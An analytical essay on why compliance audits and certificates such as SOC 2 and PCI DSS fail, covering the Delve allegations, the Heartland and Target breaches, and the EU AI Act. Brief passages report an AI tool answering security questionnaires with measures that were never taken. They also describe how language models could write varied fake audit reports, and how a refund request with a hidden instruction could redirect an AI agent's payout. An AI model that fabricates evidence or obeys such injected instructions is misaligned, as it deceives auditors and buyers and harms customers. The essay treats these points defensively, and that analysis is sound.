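In a SOC 2 report, auditors give an opinion on a company's controls, state the limits of that opinion, and restrict the report to readers who should understand both. Much of the criticism of these reports faults them for not doing something they were never meant to do. In an April 2026 episode of the Journal of Accountancy podcast, a vice president of the AICPA explained why a SOC 2 report is not a certification. The word is hard to avoid, though, and METR itself refers to its "SOC 2 Type I certification".

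The examinations also cover important security measures. METR, which holds confidential information about unreleased AI models, describes logins that require a physical key or similar device, a list of approved computers, and rules that limit researchers to the transcripts they are authorised to see. A company without such basic measures is easier to attack, whether or not it uses agents. Preparing for an audit gives it a deadline for introducing them and a reason to maintain them.

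Small samples are well suited to finding basics that are missing or badly neglected. The chance that 25 random samples all come out clean depends steeply on how often a measure fails:

| How often the measure fails | Chance of 25 clean samples |
|---|---|
| 1% | 78% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 50% | About 1 in 34 million |

If the retailer's employees approved only half the refunds, an auditor would almost certainly find out. If they missed one approval in a hundred, the auditor would probably find nothing. That is reasonable for an inexpensive test of whether people follow a procedure, but it would be poor for a test of whether an agent ever makes a serious mistake.

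The retailer also can't replace the auditor's test by pointing to a year without complaints. GAO reminds its auditors that finding no errors in the accounts isn't evidence that the related controls work, since the accounts may be right for other reasons. Similarly, the employee may have approved every refund without looking, and the refunds may all have been correct because no customer asked for one they weren't owed.

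KPMG advises buyers to first check whether a report covers the systems and services they depend on. The retailer's report might cover its website and customer database but leave out the billing agent, perhaps because the retailer added the agent after the examination. In that case, the auditor could have found no exceptions without testing any safeguard on the agent's emails.

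## When a certificate is false

A certificate is false if it states that people carried out a safeguard, or that an auditor tested one, when they didn't. An auditor can leave the retailer's billing agent out of a report without writing anything false.

### Two kinds of paper compliance

Sociologists noticed long before SOC 2 that organisations often don't do what their documents describe. Meyer and Rowan, in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), argued that organisations adopt many rules and procedures because customers, regulators and peers expect them to. When the rules get in the way of daily work, organisations keep them on paper and work differently, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. These organisations also avoid close inspection, which would expose the difference.

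Bromley and Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) distinguishes two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation doesn't carry out its stated practice. In means–ends decoupling, it does, but the practice doesn't serve its purpose.

Suppose the furniture retailer tells its auditor that an employee reads the agent's log every week, and the auditor confirms it. If the employee initials the sheet without opening the log, the auditor's statement is false. If she reads every entry but looks only for failed logins, she follows the policy and the statement is true, but she never notices an invoice going to the wrong customer.

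Audits are supposed to catch employees who initial the sheet without doing the work, but audit firms can also skip their own stated practices, such as choosing samples and examining evidence.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a San Francisco startup founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. Insight Partners, one of Delve's investors, wrote in *Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance* that the startup had used AI agents to spare more than 500 companies manual work. In late December 2025, hundreds of Delve's customers received an anonymous email saying that a publicly accessible spreadsheet contained links to their confidential audit reports, and that the reports were fraudulent.

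One recipient pooled notes with people at other customers and published the results anonymously in March 2026. The author, deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that the process worked like this:

1. Delve gave each customer ready-made policies, a risk assessment, and records of board meetings and security exercises that never took place. The customer accepted them by clicking.
2. Delve generated a report from a template that already contained the auditor's tests, the results and the final opinion.
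3. The customer added a signature, a short description of the company, a network diagram and an organisation chart.
4. An audit firm signed the report without checking the evidence independently.

Under the AICPA's rules, the auditor has to design the tests and reach the conclusions. If the second step happened as described, Delve was doing the auditor's work on evidence it had supplied.

Deepdelver's company paid $6,000, down from a first offer of $15,000, for a package that included a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break in. According to deepdelver, the company received only an automated scan. Delve also allegedly marked security training, background checks and laptop settings as complete for employees who had done nothing.

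The leaked files included 494 SOC 2 reports. A stock sentence about an "Endpoint Security Solution" appeared in 493 of them, and another, which contained a grammatical mistake, appeared in 492. These counts cover particular sentences and don't measure how similar the reports were overall, though press accounts have called the reports identical.

The test results in all 259 Type 2 reports stated that the auditor could not test the same four measures because nothing had triggered them. According to these results, no company had had a security incident, a cyber incident, a significant change in key staff or a departing customer. The cyber-incident result appeared beside a measure about holding insurance, which an auditor can check without an incident.

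Any one company might truthfully report no significant staff changes over a few months. If each company has a chance *r* of doing so, and the companies are independent, the chance that all 259 do is *r*^259. That is about 7% if *r* is 99%, and about one in 700 billion if *r* is 90%. Those sentences almost certainly didn't come from 259 separate examinations.

### What the leaked drafts can establish

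In an email to customers, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, described the leaked files as draft reports. An honest auditor could start from a pre-filled draft and correct every result that turned out to be wrong. The evidence is therefore stronger for some of the allegations than for others.

| Claim | Main evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The reports came from a shared template | The same sentences, with the same mistakes, recur in nearly all of them | Little, at least for the drafts |
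| Somebody wrote the results before any examination | Some drafts contain results and an opinion although the customer's own parts are still blank | Whether auditors revised the results later |
| Auditors signed without testing | The results are the same for companies with different circumstances | What the auditors' own working papers contain |
| Customers lacked the safeguards | The author's account of one company, and notes from others | The state of every other customer |

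The auditors' working papers would help settle the third claim in a way that comparing drafts can't, because auditors have to document which evidence they examined and when.

The fourth claim doesn't follow from the others. Scape, a company that had used Delve, wrote in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its safeguards existed and operated independently of Delve, and that the open question was whether Delve had properly verified them. Scape may well be right about its own security, but its certificate would be no evidence of that if a company without safeguards would have received the same one.

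### Delve's denial and what has happened since

Delve rejects the allegations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says it doesn't conduct audits or issue reports. In another statement, it says it doesn't fake evidence, and that independent, licensed firms collect the evidence and issue the reports under their own professional standards. Delve has also dismissed the anonymous posts as a mix of "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots" and data taken out of context, and defended policy templates as normal in the industry.

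The more serious allegation concerns templates for the auditor's results. Policy templates are common, and many small companies need roughly the same policies, but that doesn't answer this allegation. Neither does the fact that another firm signs the report, because the question is who wrote the conclusions and whether that firm tested them.

Delve's leaders also say that a malicious actor bought access to the platform to extract internal data, according to a summary of the company's post, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. That may explain how some material leaked, but it wouldn't make the test results in the drafts any more genuine. According to the same summary, Delve has halted all automation that interacts with audit work, is rebuilding its network of auditors, and is offering all active customers free re-audits and penetration tests.

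Others have acted too:

- **Customers.** Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x announced that they were moving to rival platforms, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.
- **Investors.** Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Delve, cut its ties with the company. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator* adds that Insight Partners deleted posts about its investment, then restored the main one.
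- **The accountants' professional body.** AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it doesn't name. It will take action against members who broke professional standards, and it helps state boards of accountancy deal with unlicensed firms.
- **Courts.** Plaintiffs in a federal lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, another company, have named Delve as a co-defendant, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki's *Five lawsuits Mercor data breach litigation breakdown*.

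None of these steps is a finding that Delve or its auditors fabricated anything. Customers and investors can leave a company to protect their own reputations, and a complaint sets out what the plaintiffs hope to prove.

The customers may have problems even if they didn't know a certificate was false. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be liable. The furniture retailer would be in that position if it had shown such a report to a hotel chain and the chain's billing records had then leaked.

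### Who checks the auditors

In the AICPA's peer review programme, other accountants examine a selection of each accounting firm's work once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). A firm that signs hundreds of reports a year can therefore issue many between reviews.

A reviewer who opens only one file may also miss the problem, because a report that finds no security incidents and no staff changes is unremarkable by itself. The repetition is visible only when reports are compared. In May 2026, the AICPA told peer reviewers that a single SOC 2 file is often insufficient. Journal of Accountancy reports that reviewers who suspect a problem should often select about five examinations led by different partners, then compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's. Comparing any two reports would have made repetition on the scale alleged in the Delve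 case obvious.

The profession had known about the underlying risk for years. *2024 Spring PR Prompts*, from Minnesota's society of accountants (MNCPA), refers to an alert from December 2022. It discusses the risk, among others, that auditors may rely too heavily on information from SOC 2 software without testing whether the software works as intended. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, an accountant's commentary on the case, Oliver concludes that oversight hasn't kept pace with demand for fast and cheap certificates.

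### A web shop with planted flaws

With Delve, outsiders have to infer from documents whether anyone did the checking. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019), Rahaman, Wang and Yao avoided this difficulty by building a test site to certify, with flaws they already knew. The site, BuggyCart, looked like an online shop and had 35 security flaws relevant to PCI DSS, each of which they could switch on or off.

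Researchers bought PCI scans of a shop from six providers. They fixed only the flaws that each scan required them to fix, then checked which ones remained once the shop passed. None of the six providers fully followed the PCI Council's scanning guidelines, and the shop could obtain certificates while it still had major vulnerabilities.

Planting flaws is a strong test because it leaves no doubt that the flaws were there, but it doesn't explain why the scanners missed them. A provider might lack the technology to find some flaws, keep its scans short to save money, or go easy on customers who want to pass.

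The researchers then examined 1,203 live shops with their own lightweight scanner and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. A shop that accepts cards has to comply but may never have obtained a certificate, so 86% is not the share of certificates that are false. The result still suggests that the scanners' weaknesses matter outside the laboratory.

### Hospitals that adopted security in name only

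The harm from false or empty compliance depends partly on how much the missing safeguards would have helped. Angst, Block, D'Arcy and Kelley studied this in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), using data on more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. They distinguished symbolic adopters, which acquire security technology mostly to meet outside expectations, from substantive adopters, which build it into their daily routines.

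Security technology did less to prevent breaches at hospitals that adopted it symbolically. Having more of it didn't by itself reduce breaches, and even hospitals that integrated it well needed time to benefit. A certificate that lists a hospital's security products would therefore be little help in judging its risk of a breach.

The study is weaker evidence about what happened inside each hospital, because the researchers didn't watch staff use the technology. A statistical model sorted hospitals into two groups, and it was more likely to class smaller, older, for-profit and non-academic hospitals as symbolic adopters. These hospitals may also have fewer security staff or older equipment, which could lead to breaches even if they take security seriously.

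### Who picks and pays the auditor

The furniture retailer chooses and pays its SOC 2 auditor, and needs a clean report to win customers. An auditor who reports failures may lose the retailer to a more lenient auditor. But auditors also have a licence and a reputation to protect, and clients or readers of the report may sue them over careless work.

A platform that refers customers to auditors can change this balance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor charges €10,000 for an annual examination. It would lose €10,000 a year by offending the retailer, but €2 million a year by offending a platform that refers 200 customers.

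Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) lists contract terms that can compromise an auditor in this way. A platform might set the examination fee as part of a package it sells, impose a deadline regardless of how much evidence the auditor needs, or charge the auditor for access to that evidence. The AICPA's code may also prohibit advertising that guarantees a clean audit. deepdelver recalls being told that no Delve customer had ever failed an audit.

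The profession discussed these incentives before the allegations became public. In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy article *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* warned accountants that people could question their independence if a referral platform promised its clients favourable outcomes.

Reputation can restrain lenient auditors only if readers of the reports care who signed them. In deepdelver's experience, quite a few large buyers never opened the report and simply ticked a box. Others asked to see the penetration test and the latest risk assessment behind the certificate, and found that the author's company had no such test and only a ready-made risk assessment. The company lost several deals while it tried to catch up.

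### The experiment in Gujarat

Economists have tested what happens when the audited party no longer picks and pays its auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half to a reformed system and left the rest with the usual one.

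| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a fixed rate |
| Who checked the readings | Normally nobody | Independent engineers, who repeated a random sample of them |

In the second year, auditors in the reformed system also earned more for accurate readings.

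Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in their emissions. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, as one would expect if they were choosing numbers that passed.

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction. An accurate report gave the regulator grounds to act, so running a dirty plant became riskier.

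The reform changed several things at once, so it isn't clear from the results how much each change contributed. The repeated measurements were probably important. If engineers repeat a random 20% of readings, an auditor who submits ten false ones has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one rechecked.

SOC 2 has no close equivalent. A peer reviewer mostly reads the auditor's file, and rereading invented board minutes does not show that they were invented. A back-check would send another accountant to the retailer to ask the directors about the meeting or to look up the agent's permissions in the live system. But repeating a SOC 2 test is harder than repeating a smoke measurement, because two competent accountants can disagree about whether a risk assessment is adequate. Back-checks suit factual questions best, such as whether the retailer ever restored its database from a backup.

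### Audit as ritual

The Delve allegations are largely consistent with Michael Power's argument in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued that audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much of public life without good evidence that they worked. Auditors often can't judge the work itself, so they examine the organisation's internal controls. Organisations respond by building systems that are easy to audit, and the audit then reassures outsiders who know little more about the work than before.

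Power also observed that when an audit fails, people tend to blame the particular auditor and call for more or better audits, and rarely doubt auditing itself. The response to the Delve allegations fits this pattern, since it includes free re-audits for customers and closer peer review of auditors.

Plants in Gujarat polluted less when their auditors were paid differently, so auditing there was more than a ritual. If it had been only a ritual, the new pay might have changed the auditors' reports but would not have reduced pollution. Calling for better audits was sensible there, because the old ones had failed for a fixable reason.

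Power could answer that Gujarat's auditors measured emissions, whereas his criticism applies most strongly to audits of control systems. That distinction is fair, and under it much of SOC 2 counts as ritual. It also suggests that an auditor at the retailer should read some of the agent's emails, not just the sheet on which an employee initials her weekly reading of the log.

### When AI systems write the evidence

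Delve marketed AI agents, but deepdelver describes a product made mostly of forms and fixed templates. One tool that did use AI answered security questionnaires from prospective buyers. It completed about 70% of the questions for deepdelver's company, and Delve cites the same figure in defence of its AI.

The figure doesn't measure whether the answers were true. According to deepdelver, in dozens of them the AI claimed measures that the company had never taken, such as regular drills in restoring backups, because the company's ready-made policies mentioned them. The AI repeated the false policies accurately, so a buyer who compared the answers with the policies would have found that they agreed.

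AI could also make false reports harder to detect. The allegations against Delve were easy to check because the reports repeated a template's mistakes, including a missing word that recurred in all 259 Type 2 reports. A language model could easily write 259 different reports, inventing two new managers for one company and a minor, well-handled incident for another. Peer reviewers who compared five such reports would find nothing identical.

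Anyone checking the certificate would need evidence that neither the company nor its platform can write, such as the bank's list of refunds or a conversation with the employee whose initials are on the sheet. Documents become weaker evidence that work was done when they no longer take effort to produce. In the past, faking a year of detailed meeting notes took many hours, and holding the meetings might have been easier.

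### When AI systems check the evidence

AI may help auditors too. It can read all 6,000 of the retailer's refund approvals where a person would sample 25. That removes the sampling risk but not the risk of false records, because invented approvals look just as convincing when the auditor reads all of them.

Delve's platform already included an AI assistant that, according to deepdelver, flagged the platform's evidence as insufficient more than half the time. Customers could accept the ready-made evidence anyway. If the platform had blocked the report until somebody resolved the flagged problems, the assistant's advice would have become a constraint.

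Before relying on an AI checker, an auditor should test it the way Rahaman and colleagues tested the scanners, by planting faults in the evidence and counting how many it finds. Some of the planted documents should contain hidden instructions to approve them, since a dishonest company could do the same.

An AI system can't take over the accountant's responsibility. A state board can withdraw an accountant's licence, but it has nothing comparable to take from a model. Carl Mayes, a vice president of the AICPA, told Journal of Accountancy that accountants must remain competent, objective and independent whatever tools they use.

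If companies accepted AI attestations without an accountant, the old conflict of interest would return and be easier to exploit. Changing accountants takes months, but the retailer could submit its evidence to five AI auditors in an afternoon and publish only the best verdict. If each auditor had a 20% chance of wrongly passing the retailer, and their errors were independent, the retailer would have a 67% chance of getting at least one clean report. To prevent this, customers or a regulator would have to choose the AI auditor, as the researchers chose the auditors in Gujarat, and require the retailer to disclose every verdict.

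## When the requirements are met and the harm happens anyway

Even if an honest assessor correctly finds that the furniture retailer meets every PCI DSS requirement, thieves could still steal its customers' card numbers a month later. Nobody would have faked anything, so the explanation would have to be something the requirements leave out or something that changed after the assessment. PCI DSS is well suited to studying this means–ends kind of paper compliance because its requirements are public and investigators examine many thefts of card data.

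Verizon (2015), whose security business both assesses companies and investigates breaches, calls a company "validated" if it has passed an assessment. A company is compliant only if it keeps all the required measures in place throughout the year. A validated company can still be non-compliant if the assessor overlooked something or the company later let a measure lapse.

### Heartland Payment Systems

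Heartland Payment Systems passed about 4.2 billion card transactions a year from shops to the card networks. Cheney (2010), in *Heartland Payment Systems*, summarised a workshop at which the company's chief executive, Robert Carr, explained how thieves got in. A web form coded years earlier had a flaw that allowed SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a form and the system runs them. In late 2007, attackers used the form to enter Heartland's corporate network, which was separate from its payment network. They spent almost six months hiding their activity, evading anti-virus programs and looking for a way into the payment network. Once there, they installed a sniffer, a program that copies data as it passes.

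Heartland's assessor, Trustwave, validated the company in April 2008, when the attackers were already in the corporate network. *Three processors breached, all claim to have been compliant (update 1)* (Dissent, 2009) quotes Carr's statement that the intrusion into the payment system began in May and that Heartland had changed nothing significant in between. *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* (2014), a Star Tribune investigation, puts the loss at nearly 130 million records.

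Carr blamed the assessors but not the standard. In interview excerpts on SAP Community, a forum for business software users, he called the audits "of no value whatsoever" but said "the standard is fine". He later told the Star Tribune that the assessors had overlooked one of Heartland's data centres. If so, they couldn't have known whether that centre met the requirements, and Heartland may have been validated without being compliant. Carr had an obvious interest in blaming somebody else, but he also said that a correct assessment wouldn't have stopped the breach. The flaw was hard to find, as even forensic investigators who knew that thieves had broken in needed six weeks to identify the cause.

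### Target's unheeded alerts

Trustwave also validated Target, one of the largest retailers in the United States, in September 2013. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) uses press reports and expert analyses to reconstruct what followed. Target hadn't finished its own investigation, so some details are uncertain.

| Date in 2013 | Event |
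|---|---|
| 12 November | Attackers enter Target's network, reportedly with credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor |
| 15–28 November | They try out their malware on a small number of tills |
| About 28 November | Target's Symantec anti-virus software detects malicious behaviour on a server |
| 30 November | Most tills are infected. The attackers install a program to move the stolen data out, and Target's FireEye software sends an urgent alert |
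| 2 December | Card data start to leave the company, and FireEye sends more alerts |
| 12 December | The US Justice Department tells Target about the breach |
| 19 December | Target announces the theft of about 40 million card numbers |

The FireEye alert of 30 November gave Target about two days to act before any card data left its network. Target's security team didn't react, and Target learned of the breach from the government 12 days after the alert. FireEye could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target hadn't enabled that feature. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the committee's staff thought the team might have taken it for a false positive if the system often raised alarms.

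An assessor could hardly have caught this in September. She could have checked that Target had alert software and a procedure for handling alerts, and perhaps how employees had dealt with earlier ones, but she could not have predicted from that what they would do on 30 November.

The attackers also seem to have entered through a part of the network that the assessment may not have covered. Target told investors that the assessor had examined "the portion of our network that handles payment card information". The contractor used Target's network for electronic billing, contracts and project management. PCI DSS required two-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code sent to a phone, for remote access to payment networks, but the committee's staff noted that the contractor's billing system wasn't technically related to the tills.

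### The defence that no breached company was compliant

In March 2009, Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, Ellen Richey, defended the standard by saying that nobody had yet found a breached company that was compliant at the time of its breach. Computerworld reported that Visa had removed Heartland from its list of compliant providers, and that Richey said the breach wouldn't have happened if Heartland had stayed compliant. But as Dissent pointed out, Visa hadn't said publicly which requirement Heartland failed to meet. Finextra's *PCI compliance through the looking glass* called the argument "a clever get-out".

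That depends on how investigators reach their verdict. Suppose thieves steal card numbers from the furniture retailer. An investigator finds settings from before the theft showing that a supplier's remote-access account was always on and had a shared password, and login records show that the thieves used it. PCI DSS forbids such an account. This is a real finding because the investigator identified an unmet requirement from evidence other than the breach, and the gap contributed to the theft. She might instead have found that the account was properly protected.

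Another investigator might argue that PCI DSS requires the retailer to protect card data, that thieves took the data, and that the retailer therefore wasn't compliant. This reasoning would make it true by definition that no breached company had been compliant, even if the standard were useless.

Visa published findings of the first kind in *Data Breach Findings and Mitigation Actions for the Payment System* (Jones and Chan, 2015), which drew on forensic reports about US merchants. Most of the large breached merchants had been through validation, but their "environment did not reflect what was assessed". Jones and Chan matched common weaknesses to particular requirements. For example, they linked always-on remote access to the rule on managing suppliers' accounts. But another weakness, poor separation between the card network and the rest of the company, went against only a strong recommendation.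 A thief may therefore be able to exploit it even if the company has followed every rule.

A third kind of verdict has little value, even though it isn't circular. PCI DSS has so many requirements that investigators can nearly always find one the company failed to meet, whether or not that failure helped the thieves. Version 3.2 had 851 controls by one count. If each control has a 99% chance of being in place, independently of the others, the chance that a company has all of them is 0.99^851, or about one in 5,000. Even at 99.9% per control, the chance is only 43%. Target told investors that it expected to be found non-compliant, because breached companies almost always are.

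Visa allows for the possibility that a compliant organisation could be breached. Under its *Account information security program and PCI*, it may waive penalties if a forensic investigation finds no evidence of non-compliance before or during the breach. The defence can therefore be tested, provided investigators identify which requirement failed and how the thieves exploited it.

### What Verizon's figures can and can't settle

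Much of the data behind the defence comes from Verizon. In its first report on PCI compliance, in 2010, Verizon said that breached organisations were 50% less likely to be compliant. Five years later, Verizon reported that none of the companies its forensic team had investigated after a breach in the previous ten years had been fully compliant at the time. It also compared breached companies with its assessment clients:

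| Requirement | Assessment clients that met it | Breached companies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintaining firewalls | 71% | 27% |
| Protecting stored data | 62% | 36% |
| Maintaining anti-virus software | 80% | 36% |
| Testing security | 33% | 9% |

Across the twelve requirements, the clients' compliance rate was on average 36 percentage points higher than the breached companies'. None of the breached companies met the requirement on logging and monitoring. In Verizon's 2018 report, that share was 8.4%, according to eWeek.

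Non-compliance is common among other companies too. In 2014, only 20% of Verizon's clients were fully compliant when checked some months before their final assessment. According to Security Management's *Payment Problems*, full compliance peaked at 55.4% in 2016 and fell to 27.9% in 2019. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* found that fewer than half of organisations had a programme that sustained compliance during the life of version 3.2.1, the standard's longest-running version.

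According to the 2015 report, only 28.6% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after validation. If investigators examined validated companies at random, with no breach involved, they would find about 71% non-compliant. So finding that a recently validated company, such as Heartland or Target, had fallen out of compliance is weak evidence that the lapse caused its breach.

Finding no compliant companies among those breached over ten years is harder to explain by chance. If 20% of companies are compliant and breaches happen at random, the chance that 50 breached companies are all non-compliant is 0.8^50, or about one in 70,000. Non-compliance and breaches are probably associated, although Verizon examined the two groups differently. Its investigators made only a high-level judgement on each requirement, which could make breached companies look better than they were. But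 they also knew a breach had occurred and were looking for failures, which could make those companies look worse.

Even a real association doesn't establish that compliance prevents breaches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that well-run companies are more often compliant and less often breached, but compliance itself makes no difference:

| | Well-run companies | Badly run companies |
|---|---|---|
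| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Compliant | 800 | 200 |
| Breaches among compliant companies | 8 (1%) | 10 (5%) |
| Breaches among the others | 2 (1%) | 40 (5%) |

Only 18 of the 60 breached companies (30%) are compliant, compared with 51% of the companies that were not breached. An analyst who ignored how well the companies were run might attribute this gap of 21 percentage points to the standard.

Company size could have a similar effect. In Visa's data, the smallest class of merchants accounted for 93% of compromises in 2014 and 2015, while Verizon's clients were organisations that had hired an assessor. Attackers may also switch off protections once they are inside, so some failures may result from the breach rather than cause it. Verizon acknowledged that it couldn't run a controlled experiment to compare the breach rates of compliant and non-compliant companies. A bank could get closer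 to one by helping a random half of its small merchants meet the requirements and then counting breaches in both halves.

### Problems that remain under perfect compliance

In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) read three US security standards line by line and asked what could still go wrong in an organisation that did exactly what each standard required. At least three researchers read each standard, and they discarded any problem they couldn't all agree on.

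| Standard | Controls | Problems found | Rated high or extremely high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax data (IRS Publication 1075) | 309 | 81 | 15 |
| Card data (PCI DSS 3.2) | 851 | 46 | 8 |
| Electric grid (NERC CIP 007-6) | 79 | 21 | 5 |

One of the high-risk problems in PCI DSS was that it didn't say who had to repair weaknesses found in a penetration test, or by when. An assessor told the researchers that companies often put off the repairs, then assign one or two employees to finish them in the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. A company could leave a known weakness unrepaired for most of the year and still pass.

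Two other passages gave companies a reason to do less. If a company had automated monitoring for unauthorised wireless devices, the assessor had to check it, so a company without such monitoring had one fewer check to fail. Stevens and colleagues rated this problem as low risk.

An outside expert with 18 years of experience reviewed 20 of the 46 PCI DSS problems, including all eight rated high risk. He confirmed 18 from his own experience and considered the other two plausible. His review supports the list, but he was only one person, and the risk ratings are judgements, not counts of breaches. The researchers also read the standards literally, but all four of the study's experts had seen auditors use them as line-by-line checklists.

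The count of 46 applies to a version of PCI DSS that is no longer in force. While drafting version 4, the Council told the researchers that it had already adopted one of their recommendations, about which parts of a network the standard covers. The study still shows that a company can follow a detailed standard exactly and have serious weaknesses.

### The case for the standard

The small merchants in Visa's forensic reports had shared passwords, always-on remote access, no anti-malware software and no security monitoring. None had completed a PCI DSS validation before the breach. A standard that gets such shops to stop sharing passwords is useful even if it wouldn't stop the thieves who robbed Heartland. Verizon's clients also improved on 11 of the 12 requirements between 2013 and 2014, by an average of 18 percentage points across the standard. The later fall in full compliance shows that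 such gains don't always last.

Famous breaches are also a biased sample because they leave out the breaches that the standard prevented. Suppose 20 of 1,000 validated shops would have lost card data without the standard, and the standard prevents half of those breaches. Investigators then examine the ten shops that were breached, while the ten that were protected produce no forensic report or Senate inquiry. The Star Tribune found at least six other companies that were breached after Trustwave had passed them, but Trustwave had performed thousands of audits, most with no known problem afterwards.

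The PCI Council's spokesman told the newspaper that the standards are "the floor, not the ceiling". That is a fair reply to anyone who expects a certificate to guarantee safety, but it fits poorly with Visa's defence. If the standards are only a floor, thieves should sometimes rob companies that meet them. When investigators never find a robbed company that was compliant, the most likely reasons are that very few companies stay compliant or that investigators can always find something wrong.

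### An agent that changes after the audit

These cases point to three causes: an assessment that covers too little, an assessment made at one moment, and threats that the standard's authors didn't foresee. All three could affect the furniture retailer. Suppose its assessor visits in January, when the billing agent can look up invoices and send email but can't reach the payment system. The assessor leaves the agent out of the assessment. In March, an employee gives the agent a tool for refunding card payments. In May, the agent's supplier replaces the underlying model. The retailer isn't assessed again until the following January.

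**Scope.** The refund tool connects the customer-service network to the payment network, so an intruder who controls the agent can now move from one to the other, as the attackers did at Heartland. Somebody would have to notice in March that the assessment no longer covers everything it should. Stevens and colleagues found that the tax-data standard required a review after any "significant change" but didn't define the term, which let reviewers dismiss every change as insignificant. The email to Arno Keller is a different scope problem. PCI DSS protects card data, so the retailer could have sent him Anna's home address and purchases on the day of the assessment and still have passed.

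**Timing.** Suppose the assessor had included the agent and tried 50 times to make it reveal another customer's details, and it had refused every time. Those results apply only to January's model. Heartland said its system had stayed much the same between the certificate and the theft, but the retailer's supplier replaces the model while the agent's name, credentials and instructions stay the same. The retailer could record the model version and permissions on the day of the assessment, check every night whether they have changed, and repeat the 50 attempts whenever they have. It can do this only if the supplier discloses when the model changes.

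**Unforeseen threats.** Carr described the theft of data in transit as relatively new at the time of the Heartland breach, when thieves had mostly gone after stored data. Later they began to steal card numbers as customers typed them, by tampering with the scripts that run on web shops' pages. van Oosten and Ward (2024), in *The Verizon 2024 Payment Security Report*, argue that companies should have made this a priority before version 4.0 of PCI DSS added rules on payment-page scripts, because compliance programmes "lag behind risks". (Ward's company sells protection against such scripts.)

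For the billing agent, the new threat could be a refund request with a hidden instruction to send the money to a different card. Anti-virus software wouldn't flag the request because it is ordinary text, and the agent would issue the refund with its own valid credentials. The message would have been harmless in January because the agent had no refund tool. The new model might follow the instruction in June, though the old one might have ignored it in April.

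*Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) describes how organisations often add their own measures where they think a standard falls short. The retailer could have the refund tool return money only to the card that paid for the purchase. That would block the hidden instruction whichever model the supplier installs, provided the agent can't change the tool.

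## What rules and certificates for AI require

Rules and certificates written specifically for AI call for records, a person able to intervene, and limits on the system. A furniture retailer with an AI billing agent, for example, could log every refund, name an employee who can stop the agent, and use a refund tool that returns money only to the card that paid for the purchase. The rules and certificates differ considerably in how much of each measure they require and in how it is checked.

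### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most of its detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Others are part of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act a week before the start date to postpone them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

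The retailer's billing agent is probably not high-risk, because answering questions about invoices isn't one of these uses, though EU data protection law still covers Anna Keller's invoices. If the retailer also buys an agent that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, the duties will apply, because this is an employment use. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces both definitions. The agent's supplier is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. If the retailer built the agent itself, it would be both.

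The European Commission publishes the official wording article by article.

| Article | Who must act | Key words | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | The system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" | A record |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs for "at least six months" | A record |
| Article 14 | Provider | People can "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" | A person able to intervene |
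| Article 26 | Deployer | Keep logs for "at least six months", and give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" | A record and a person able to intervene |
| Article 15 | Provider | The system must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" | Reliable performance, including under attack |

**Logs.** Article 12 describes what logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but mostly doesn't list what they must contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when people used the system, which database it searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. For the agent that ranks applicants, the article doesn't specify whether the log must name the employee who approved a rejection. Without that name, an auditor may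 be unable to tell whether anyone approved it. Article 12 also doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident.

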